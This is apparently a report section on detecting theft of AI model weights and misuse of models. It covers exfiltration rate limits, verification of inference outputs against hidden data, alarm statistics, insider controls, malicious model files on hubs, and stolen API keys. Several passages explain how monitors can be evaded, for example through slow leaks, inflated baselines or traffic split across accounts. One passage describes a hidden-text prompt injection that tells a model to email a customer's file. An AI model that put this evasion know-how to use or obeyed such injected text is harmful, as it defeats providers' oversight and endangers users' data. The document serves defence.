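SL4 also includes a continuous test, in which the provider has a program inside the protected environment repeatedly try to copy itself and reach the internet. If the program succeeds, the provider knows the isolation has failed and doesn't have to wait for a real theft to find out. However, the test covers only the escape routes that someone programmed.

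A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake set of weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. RAND includes honeypots from SL3 upward but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. False alerts should be rare, because the only harmless access comes from programs such as backup tools and security scanners. But a thief who already knows where the real weights are has no need to open the fake ones.

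### How long a theft takes

A thief who copies the weights over a network has to move a known amount of data through a connection of known speed. The time in seconds is

T = 8Nb/r

where N is the number of weights, b the number of bytes per weight, r the rate in bits per second, and 8 the number of bits in a byte. For the trillion-weight model at one byte each, the thief has to move 8 trillion bits. An egress limit lengthens the theft by lowering r.

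A thief can shorten the transfer by taking less data. RAND advises providers to assume that four bits per weight will be enough, since models compressed this far still perform decently. It adds that, for some models, perhaps 25% of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Many large models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token, and a thief might not need all of them.

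| Outbound rate | Full set, one byte per weight | Full set, four bits per weight | A quarter of the set, four bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |

Using k parallel channels at the same rate also shortens the theft, to T = 8Nb/(kr). A hundred servers limited to 1 Mbit/s each could send out all the weights in 22 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At 1 Mbit/s per server, this would take 13 minutes. An egress limit therefore has to apply to all connections combined, and the monitoring software has to add up their traffic over weeks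 or months.

An egress limit gives the provider time to detect and stop a theft. If that takes D seconds, the limit r, in bits per second, must be below 8Nb/D for N weights of b bytes each. For 30 days, this is about 3 Mbit/s for the full set at one byte per weight. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which lowers the limit to 0.3 Mbit/s or less. The limit only delays the thief, so it doesn't prevent the theft if nobody examines the traffic within those 30 days. At 1 Mbit/s a thief needs 93 days, and a six-month gap between access reviews is almost twice that long.

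Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before people can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. Lowering the limit can turn the fastest kind into a slower one. But a model stays dangerous for longer than it stays commercially competitive, so a provider worried about weapons misuse should be less reassured that a theft would take two years than a provider worried about rivals.

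### Why low limits are controversial

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some said they were incredibly useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

At SL3, RAND would let researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below, say, 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and limiting the number of accounts to 50. If all 50 researchers used their full quota, they would take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy the full terabyte, but an attacker with 50 stolen accounts would need 20 months, or two months if the useful size is ten times smaller, as RAND assumes. The personal quotas therefore need a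 separate limit on total output.

At SL4, RAND's example limit for all continuous connections out of a protected installation is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the same model, this is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kbit/s. At four bytes of text per token, the installation could send only about 400 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. RAND says the limit needs more research. A provider with many customers would probably have to accept a much higher limit, spread the service over many installations (which multiplies the channels again) or find another way to check what leaves.

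In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's report on these safeguards lists egress bandwidth controls alongside change management, control of the software on employees' devices, and two-person authorisation, all meant to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the egress controls as a way to both detect and prevent theft.

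The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as saying that the controls can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". According to the same passage, Anthropic expected to reach limits so low that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to take the weights before being detected. The wording suggests it had not yet reached them. Outsiders would need to know the rate to calculate how long the limit would delay an attacker.

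Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version commits the company to keeping at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The commitment is to a level of protection, so Anthropic could presumably meet it with a different egress limit.

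### Checking that answers carry no hidden data

A provider cannot block a model's responses, because customers expect them. An attacker who controls an inference server could therefore hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues assume a service that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day. If all of that text were stolen data, it could carry a one-terabyte model out in about a day.

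They propose checking the answers by repeating the computation. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway outside the inference server records each prompt, answer and seed in an append-only log.
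2. An isolated verification server takes a secret random sample of these records and processes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Software scores how plausible each token in the answer is given the seed, and the security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the trusted copy would have produced.

The second run takes less computing time than the first because the verification server already has the full answer and can check all its tokens in one pass. For short texts, Rinberg and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of the first run. The server can also check just a small sample of messages. Their assumptions imply about 500 million messages a day. If 1% of these carried stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of them a day on average.

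Some harmless answers will also differ, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. To avoid detection, an attacker must stay within this variation, which limits how much data each answer can carry.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated this limit for several open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, the data an attacker could send without detection fell below 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, so the theft would take over 200 days instead of one. The bound applies to any attack of this kind, whatever the attacker's method. But the paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.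 If the rate applies to single tokens, a harmless 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

The bound also assumes that the attacker can't control the verification server, alter the log, predict the sample or get data out by another route, such as the timing of responses. An intruder who has taken over the inference servers may well be able to reach the verification server too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it, if necessary with almost no network connection. The method detects theft but doesn't stop it unless the provider withholds responses until they pass verification. It will also flag software bugs, which helps engineers but adds to the analysts' work.

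### From odd tokens to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how many odd tokens should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) show in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that this is difficult to decide. They tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token in the earlier paper's most dangerous class. The rule fired on harmless traffic in at least 98% of test runs for every model, but never fired on one of the two attacks tested. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the earlier paper.)

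Their alternative accumulates evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer is odd, meaning it contains a difference that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. At most a share q of harmless answers are odd, which the provider estimates in advance from trusted traffic, and λ sets how strongly each answer changes the score. For example, with q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an odd answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a normal one halves it. If 10% of answers are odd, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so harmless traffic doesn't raise the score on average. If an attack makes five of ten answers odd, the score rises from 1 to about 157.

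The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow the same probability for an error in estimating q, so the total risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is at most 1%. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of an odd answer, and adjusts λ as evidence comes in.

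In tests on four models, the method detected an attacker who did not know the seed in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can imitate harmless variation better. On one model, the method detected this attacker in every run at the two higher of three data rates tested, but on another it never did so within 250 answers at any rate. No harmless run raised an alarm, but this evidence is limited because the 1,000 test runs per setting were resampled from a small set of recorded answers.

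The undetected attacks were slow, with the fastest sending out about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief who controlled all of 1,000 GB of text a day, at four bytes per token, would need almost three years to take a terabyte. 250 answers are therefore a tiny part of a real theft. Longer monitoring might catch the theft, unless the attacker stays below the estimated harmless rate q, where the score would not tend to rise.

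Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks can carry small secrets. A 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens at that rate, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. The registry of copies should therefore include encrypted backups, and the key should stay in hardware that the inference software cannot read.

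The 1% guarantee holds only while traffic resembles the trusted sample. A new model, a software update or a different mix of customers can change the harmless rate, and the provider then has to estimate it again. An attacker who was present during the measurement could inflate q and use the higher value to avoid detection afterwards.

### Insiders with valid access

An insider whose job includes reading the weights uses a genuine login and a managed device, and their bulk read may be part of an assigned task. Background checks offer limited protection, because an honest employee can become a threat after joining. RAND describes how intelligence services may pretend to be someone the employee sympathises with, ask for a small favour and then use it to blackmail the employee.

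Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that software cannot detect. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND recommends training staff to report such behaviour, but in most of the cases apparently no one noticed any.

A better approach is to restrict authorized access so that theft requires an unauthorized action. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, researchers have no direct read access to the weights. Instead, they can use a reviewed interface that runs or fine-tunes the model and returns only results, run their own code on a server with a strict output limit, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. To steal the weights, an insider then has to change the interface code, exceed the output limit or bring a storage device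 into the room, and each of these actions can raise an alert.

Changes to the interface code become especially sensitive. RAND requires approval by at least two people, but an attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change and approve it overnight. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that other staff can see and block the change. The monitoring software could also report pairs of employees who always approve each other's requests.

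The number of people with access to the weights matters as much as the monitoring. The true rate is unknown, but suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning against the provider or losing control of their account. The probability of at least one such case in a year is then 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50. A smaller group also gives analysts fewer accounts to monitor, so they can examine each more closely.

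### The cost to research

Critics object that close monitoring slows research and damages trust between a company and its staff. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND also acknowledges that its SL3 interfaces would rule out many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, because they need full access to the weights.

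RAND replies that better interfaces greatly reduce the conflict. People who only need to query or fine-tune the model can do so through reviewed functions, without handling the weight files. The strictest monitoring then applies to a few dozen people instead of the entire research staff. The argument is persuasive for the majority who don't need the files, provided the company builds the interfaces before it removes the old access.

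The reply is less convincing for researchers who study a model's internal calculations. A large model might produce 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 2 MB per token, so a monthly quota of 1 GB would cover only 500 tokens. These researchers would have to analyze the numbers where the weights are stored and take out only summaries, or work in the isolated room. Both are possible, but they make it harder to follow up an unexpected result.

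Trust depends partly on whether staff know what the company records. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their use of the weights, because this deters theft. But at SL4 it also recommends several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A company can do both by announcing that hidden monitoring exists, which systems it covers and who may examine the records, while keeping the detection rules secret. It can also limit the monitoring to the weights and the systems that protect them, so that researchers' private messages are not recorded. RAND's evidence on the drawbacks of such controls is expert opinion, so a provider that introduces them would benefit from measuring how much longer experiments take and how many exceptions researchers request.

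## Events in the distribution of models

Before distributing a model, a provider can keep every copy of its weights on machines it monitors. After distribution, other organisations also hold copies, and their records will contain much of the evidence of a swapped file or a malicious imitation.

### Four routes to the user

On a public hub such as Hugging Face, anyone can upload a model and usually anyone can download it. In a cloud marketplace, a cloud company's customers choose a model from a catalogue and run it on rented machines. In a partner deployment, the developer delivers the weights to a partner company, which runs them under contract. An on-device package puts a smaller model inside an app or operating system, so it runs on the user's phone or laptop.

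| Route | Developer can record | Host can record | Recipient can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub | Its own uploads and file changes; download totals | Logins, uploads and downloads by every account; scan results | Version and hashes received; what the machine did while loading the model |
| Cloud marketplace | Versions submitted; the usage figures the host shares | Which version the catalogue holds and which customers run it | Deployments, requests, outbound connections |
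| Partner deployment | Delivery; releases of decryption keys | Server starts and access to the weights (the partner is often the host) | The same, plus each request |
| On-device package | Builds, update checks, crash reports | App store submissions and installs | Installed version; failed signature checks |

The developer and the recipient each know only which files they handled, so they have to compare hashes to find out whether the files that arrived are the ones that were sent. The developer has the least information about on-device packages, because the device has to decrypt the model to run it, so a determined owner can copy it without creating any record that reaches the developer.

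### Signing a model

If a developer publishes the hashes on the download page, an intruder who can replace the model there can probably replace the hashes as well. A digital signature is harder to fake because creating it requires a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Developers can use it with Sigstore, an open-source signing service, in which case the process has four steps:

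1. A program computes the hash of every file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest. Sigstore asks the signer to log in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity for a few minutes. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
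3. Sigstore publishes the signature in a transparency log, which is a public append-only log.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The recipient also states which identity and which identity provider they expect.

Recipients need to check the signer's identity as well as the signature, because anyone can sign a model with their own account and a valid signature proves only who signed it.

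The simplest event that signing creates is a failed verification. Many failures will have ordinary causes, such as an interrupted download or a configuration file edited after signing. Tampering becomes more plausible if one file differs but has the expected size. An unexpected signer may be a new employee on the release team or an impostor.

A log entry that the developer did not make is the most serious of these events, because it suggests that someone has taken over the developer's signing identity. Recipients cannot detect this because the signature is valid and carries the right name, but the developer can detect it by regularly comparing the log with its own list of releases. OMS also allows developers to sign with an ordinary key and no public log. If someone steals such a key, the developer may not find out until a recipient reports a strange model.

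A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. Signatures would help against impersonation if developers signed their releases and users insisted on signed models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI model and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. According to the security company HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting a signature format. As long as many legitimate models are unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of an attack.

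### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can import and call functions. A malicious file can therefore start a program as soon as someone loads it. Formats such as Safetensors avoid this by storing only data in a fixed layout.

Pickle remains common despite the safer alternatives. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The most popular of these files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

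Code can also come in separate Python files alongside the weights. Loading software typically runs these files only if the user turns on a setting such as trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this setting as a critical security concern. However, SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw, disclosed on 4 June, that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off.

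A recipient can find the clearest traces of a malicious model on the machine that loads it. Loading weights normally involves reading files and filling memory. It should not open a command shell, read the user's passwords or contact an unfamiliar address, so monitoring software can raise an alert when it does. Some recipients also use a restricted loader, which blocks any function outside an approved list. Each blocked load is worth recording, although many will involve harmless models. In a test, a restricted loader called PickleBall blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

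### How well hubs' scanners work

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (September 2025) called Hugging Face the only major hub with built-in scanners. Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file without loading it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This is quick, but many of the listed functions also have legitimate uses.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function which attackers also use. Users can also easily ignore a "caution" label when it appears on a third of the files.

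*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads each model on an isolated machine, gives it a made-up input and records the resulting requests to the operating system. Ali and Case ran it on models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. In a longer run on Hugging Face, lasting until 19 August, it found 105 more among 224,164 models.

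The next table compares ModelShield with four static scanners on these 41 models and on a separate set of harmless ones.

| Tool | Detected, of 41 malicious models | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

The scanners missed malicious models mainly because the code used a function that was not on the scanner's list or the file was packaged in a format the scanner could not read. Fickling's 33 detections are little evidence that it can tell malicious models from harmless ones, because it also flagged every harmless model.

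ModelShield's perfect score is partly circular because it was measured on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield itself found. Ali and Case checked for others by running all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had found 5 of those 8. If this sample was typical, the 105,000 Hugging Face uploads contained about 84 malicious models, roughly twice the 41 that ModelShield reported, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate. ModelShield also cannot detect code that stays inactive during the test, such as code that waits for a date or a particular input.

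Of the 41 classed as malicious, Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware, so most of the others were presumably tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It claimed to be a Qwen2 language model, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kB. It stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. According to Ali's advisory, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet run. A simple comparison of the stated and actual file sizes would have caught it.

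The base-rate problem applies to hubs too. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model to judge the result. It caught all 92 malicious files in their own benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But if 8 in every 10,000 uploads are malicious, that error rate produces about 70 false alerts for every 8 correct ones. That is still far fewer than the 557 false alerts from the four static scanners, and a hub could use a slower tool like ModelShield to check the models that remain. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process nearly 5,000 a day.

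A campaign that began in September 2026 avoided the pickle scanners by putting its code in separate Python files. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The code mined cryptocurrency, and some versions gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic checks had found nothing. Nine of the victims' machines, apparently from one cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

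### Tokens, accounts and old names

Whoever controls an account on a model hub decides what people download under its name. Programs log in with access tokens, which developers sometimes accidentally leave in published code. Anyone who obtains a token with write access can replace a model's files.

The developer should look for new tokens, tokens used from unfamiliar addresses, and tokens used to write after months of only reading. It should also match every file change with a planned release and immediately check any change without one, even if it came from a valid account. The hub's records may be unreliable if an intruder gets into the hub itself, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the developer also needs its own list of published hashes.

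Attackers could also exploit the names of deleted accounts. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that after an author deletes an account, someone else could register its name and upload a malicious model under the same name as the original. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud providers' catalogues could fetch such models by name, and warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

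When a new owner registers a model developer's former name on a hub, the original developer may get no alert because it no longer has an account. The hub can detect that the name has a new owner and that other systems still request it. Recipients can protect themselves by pinning the model to the exact version and hashes they approved, as they would with a software package.

Files can also turn malicious without the account changing hands. On 22 and 24 November 2026, an account called Mir2k uploaded two models, each with a Windows program hidden in a part of the file that loading software ignores. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how an update on 26 November changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. After that, the model began every answer with a command to extract and start the program. *Скачанные нейросети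 сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model did not infect anyone, because the user still had to run the command.

Both models used GGUF, a format that holds data rather than code, so a rule that trusted files based on their format would have passed them. A hub that scanned only the first upload would also have missed the new template. Scanners need to run again after every change and examine text as well as code.

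Only the host can see patterns across many accounts. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that 175 Hugging Face accounts, most registered the year before, hosted 3,501 pages that appeared on the same day. Each page might look harmless by itself. On 24 November 2026, an account that had published a credential-stealing model came back five hours later under a new name. Its second model drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), although Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. A hub can catch returning attackers more easily if it links accounts by an internal number that stays the same when the name changes.

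### What the developer can no longer see

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can see downloads but not users' prompts, the model's outputs or who has modified the model. A criminal can run the model on a private server to commit fraud, and the provider has no account to suspend.

Download counts are a poor measure of how widely a model is used. One download can supply a thousand servers, while an automated test that downloads the model on every run can add thousands of downloads for a single user. Attackers can also inflate the figures. A fake OpenAI repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and The Hacker News reports suspicions that many were artificial. A genuine download of a malicious model does not always lead to an infection, because some people never load the file.

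Modifications are just as hard to track. Someone can retrain a published model on their own machine to remove its safeguards, and the developer finds out only if that person uploads or describes the result. A search for the original hashes will miss the altered weights, as it misses converted copies inside the company. Developers can look for models labeled as derived from theirs, but an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can omit the label.

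Some hubs let developers require users to have an account, give contact details and accept a licence before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of first recipients, but no record of where they send their copies. The developer could also release the model through its own service first and publish the weights later, which would give it some months of request logs to learn from.

### Recalls and withdrawn versions

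If a developer discovers that an intruder altered a model before release, the host of a cloud marketplace can block new deployments and contact the customers who run the altered version. A contract can require a partner to delete the files and confirm the deletion. An app update can replace the model on every device that connects to the internet.

The developer can remove the files from a public hub and publish a notice, but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. The notice should list the hashes of the affected files, so that recipients can search their own storage, and anything else they should check. Antipov relays the advice that anyone who loaded the mining models should replace every credential the machine could reach, because deleting the miner may leave a back door in place.

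A withdrawn model still passes signature verification because its files have not changed since the developer signed them. Recipients therefore need a separate list of withdrawn versions, and their loading software has to check it. The developer should also keep its hub account open after withdrawing a model, since deleting the account could let someone else take the name.

Copies of removed models often remain available elsewhere. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models and three other malicious ones, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a copy of one was still available through Ollama, another service for distributing models. In the mining campaign, the attacker created 19 more repositories within days of the first removals.

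Recalls therefore work best when recipients want to comply, for example because the old version endangers their own machines. If the developer withdraws a model because criminals are misusing it, the criminals have good reason to keep their copies.

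## Events in inference systems

A provider that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model can record every request. These records are its main evidence of misuse by outsiders. They may also contain customers' secrets, so the provider has to decide how much of each request to keep.

### One request, seven records

Suppose an insurance company uses a provider's model to answer emails. One email contains an instruction, written in white text on a white background, for the model to forward the customer's file to an outside address. The insurer's software sends this email to the provider in an ordinary request. The table shows the request's path through the system.

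| Point | What the system can record | What the record can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | API key, account, network address, success or failure | A key in use from an unfamiliar country |
| Quota | Requests and tokens used, limits reached | Sudden growth; an account that always stays just below its limit |
| Input filter | Classifier scores, filter version, decision | Jailbreak attempts; instructions hidden in a document |
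| Model | Model version, settings, token counts, duration; the prompt and answer if the provider keeps them | The same prompt template arriving thousands of times |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, account whose permissions it used | An action the user did not ask for |
| Output filter | Scores, text withheld | A harmful answer that the input filter did not prevent |
| Billing | Tokens charged, payment method | The cost of a stolen key; accounts that share a card |

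In the example, the authentication, quota and billing records look normal because the insurer did send the request. The input filter may flag the hidden line. If it doesn't, the first clear sign is a tool call that addresses an email to a stranger. The email tool probably runs on the insurer's own computers, so the provider sees the model's instruction to the tool but may never learn whether the email was sent.

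The log should also label the source of each piece of text. Without labels, an investigator reading the stored prompt can't tell whether the insurer or the email's author wrote the suspicious line. Many services stream their answers, sending words as the model produces them, so a filter may stop an answer partway through. The log then has to show how much the customer had already received.

### Stolen credentials

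Criminals who steal an API key or a cloud password can run expensive models at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after intruders took Amazon cloud credentials from a server running an outdated web framework. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day. Four months later, it estimated that the cost for newer models could exceed $100,000 a day.

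Before running any models, the intruders sent deliberately invalid requests, because the error messages showed whether the credentials gave access to a model. They also queried Amazon's service to check whether the account was logging prompts. Ordinary applications rarely do either, so these requests are better signals than a rise in traffic. Other signs include a key that suddenly calls several models it has never used, and a change to the logging settings.

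Attackers can also use stolen keys to carry out further attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. One member of the group had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In such cases, the account under investigation belongs to a victim, so banning it without asking the customer would punish the wrong party.

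Microsoft discovered another theft through a filter designed to catch harmful content. In July 2024 it noticed that people were using keys stolen from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service to generate images that broke its rules. It traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed credentials, built software to get around the safeguards and resold access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and named four alleged members in February 2025.

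Growth and migration cause most of the false alarms. A customer that launches a new product may switch to a larger model, move to another region and triple its traffic on the same day, which looks much like theft. The customer can usually recognise its own launch, so it makes sense to send it these alerts as well. A spending cap on each key limits the loss even if nobody reads the alert.

### Why one account is too small a unit

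Early work on detecting model extraction looked at how one customer's queries were spread out. Juuti and colleagues presented the best-known method, PRADA, in 2019. It was designed for models that sort images into classes. For each new image x, the detector calculates the distance to the nearest earlier image that the same customer sent and the model put in the same class:

d(x) = min ‖x − y‖, over all earlier images y in that class

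Ordinary customers send natural photographs, and the distances between these images roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks known at the time created many queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which produced an unnatural cluster of distances. PRADA uses a standard statistic, W, to measure how well the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alert when W falls below a threshold. In the original tests, it detected every known attack without a false alarm.

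Atli and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can evade PRADA by sending natural photographs from a public collection instead of altered ones. They could still detect queries that looked unlike the customers' images, but not an attacker whose images came from the same distribution as the customers'. Karchmer (2023) proved that, for some simple kinds of model, no efficient detector can both let ordinary customers work freely and stop every extraction attack, assuming that a well-known cryptographic problem is hard. The proof covers small decision trees, so it doesn't settle the question for language models, but it rules out an efficient detector that works for every model.

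All these methods also depend on analyzing the attacker's queries together. If an attacker splits 12,000 prompts a day evenly among 300 accounts, each account sends 40, which is too few to trigger an alarm set at 1,000 prompts per account.

Providers try to group accounts before they examine the prompts. Software can link two accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. It has to give rarer links more weight, since two accounts with the same card probably have the same owner, while a university's network address may link thousands of students. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, a program that weights every link equally will treat A and C as accomplices, even though nothing links them directly.

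The software can then look for a common template within each group. One simple method cuts every prompt into overlapping runs of five words and compares the sets:

J = (runs in both prompts) / (runs in either prompt)

If two prompts each have 100 different runs and share 80 of them, J = 80/120, or about 0.67. Unrelated prompts score close to 0. One pair of similar prompts means little, because people copy prompts from websites, but thousands of near-identical prompts from accounts that also share payment cards are much harder to explain that way.

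### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave counts in February. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and a September report by 93.5 The Lloyd give Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives those for Moonshot. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports OpenAI's count. The companies made all the attributions themselves.

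| Reported by | Attributed to | Period | Accounts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Unnamed | Reported in February | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Reported in February | About 24,000 for these three campaigns together | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Reported in February | (As above) | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Reported in February | (As above) | Over 13 million exchanges |
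| Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July | Not given | Over 23 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | A ten-day period | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 relayed customer requests |
| OpenAI | A core cluster to people associated with Moonshot | 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 requests |

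The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. The numbers of accounts also differ so much that Anthropic may have counted accounts differently each time.

In the first Alibaba count, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. OpenAI's figures are even lower, at around four requests per account over two days. No sensible limit on a single account would have caught these requests. OpenAI found them by their shared extraction pattern, and followed related prompt patterns to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It says it had fully disrupted the cluster's activity by 28 July.

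Anthropic says it linked DeepSeek's accounts through their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In the MiniMax case, the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product plans, and nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Resellers make such links harder to find because they run what Anthropic calls "hydra cluster" networks, in which a new account replaces each one the provider bans. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to mask where they came from, which makes network addresses unreliable evidence of an account's origin.

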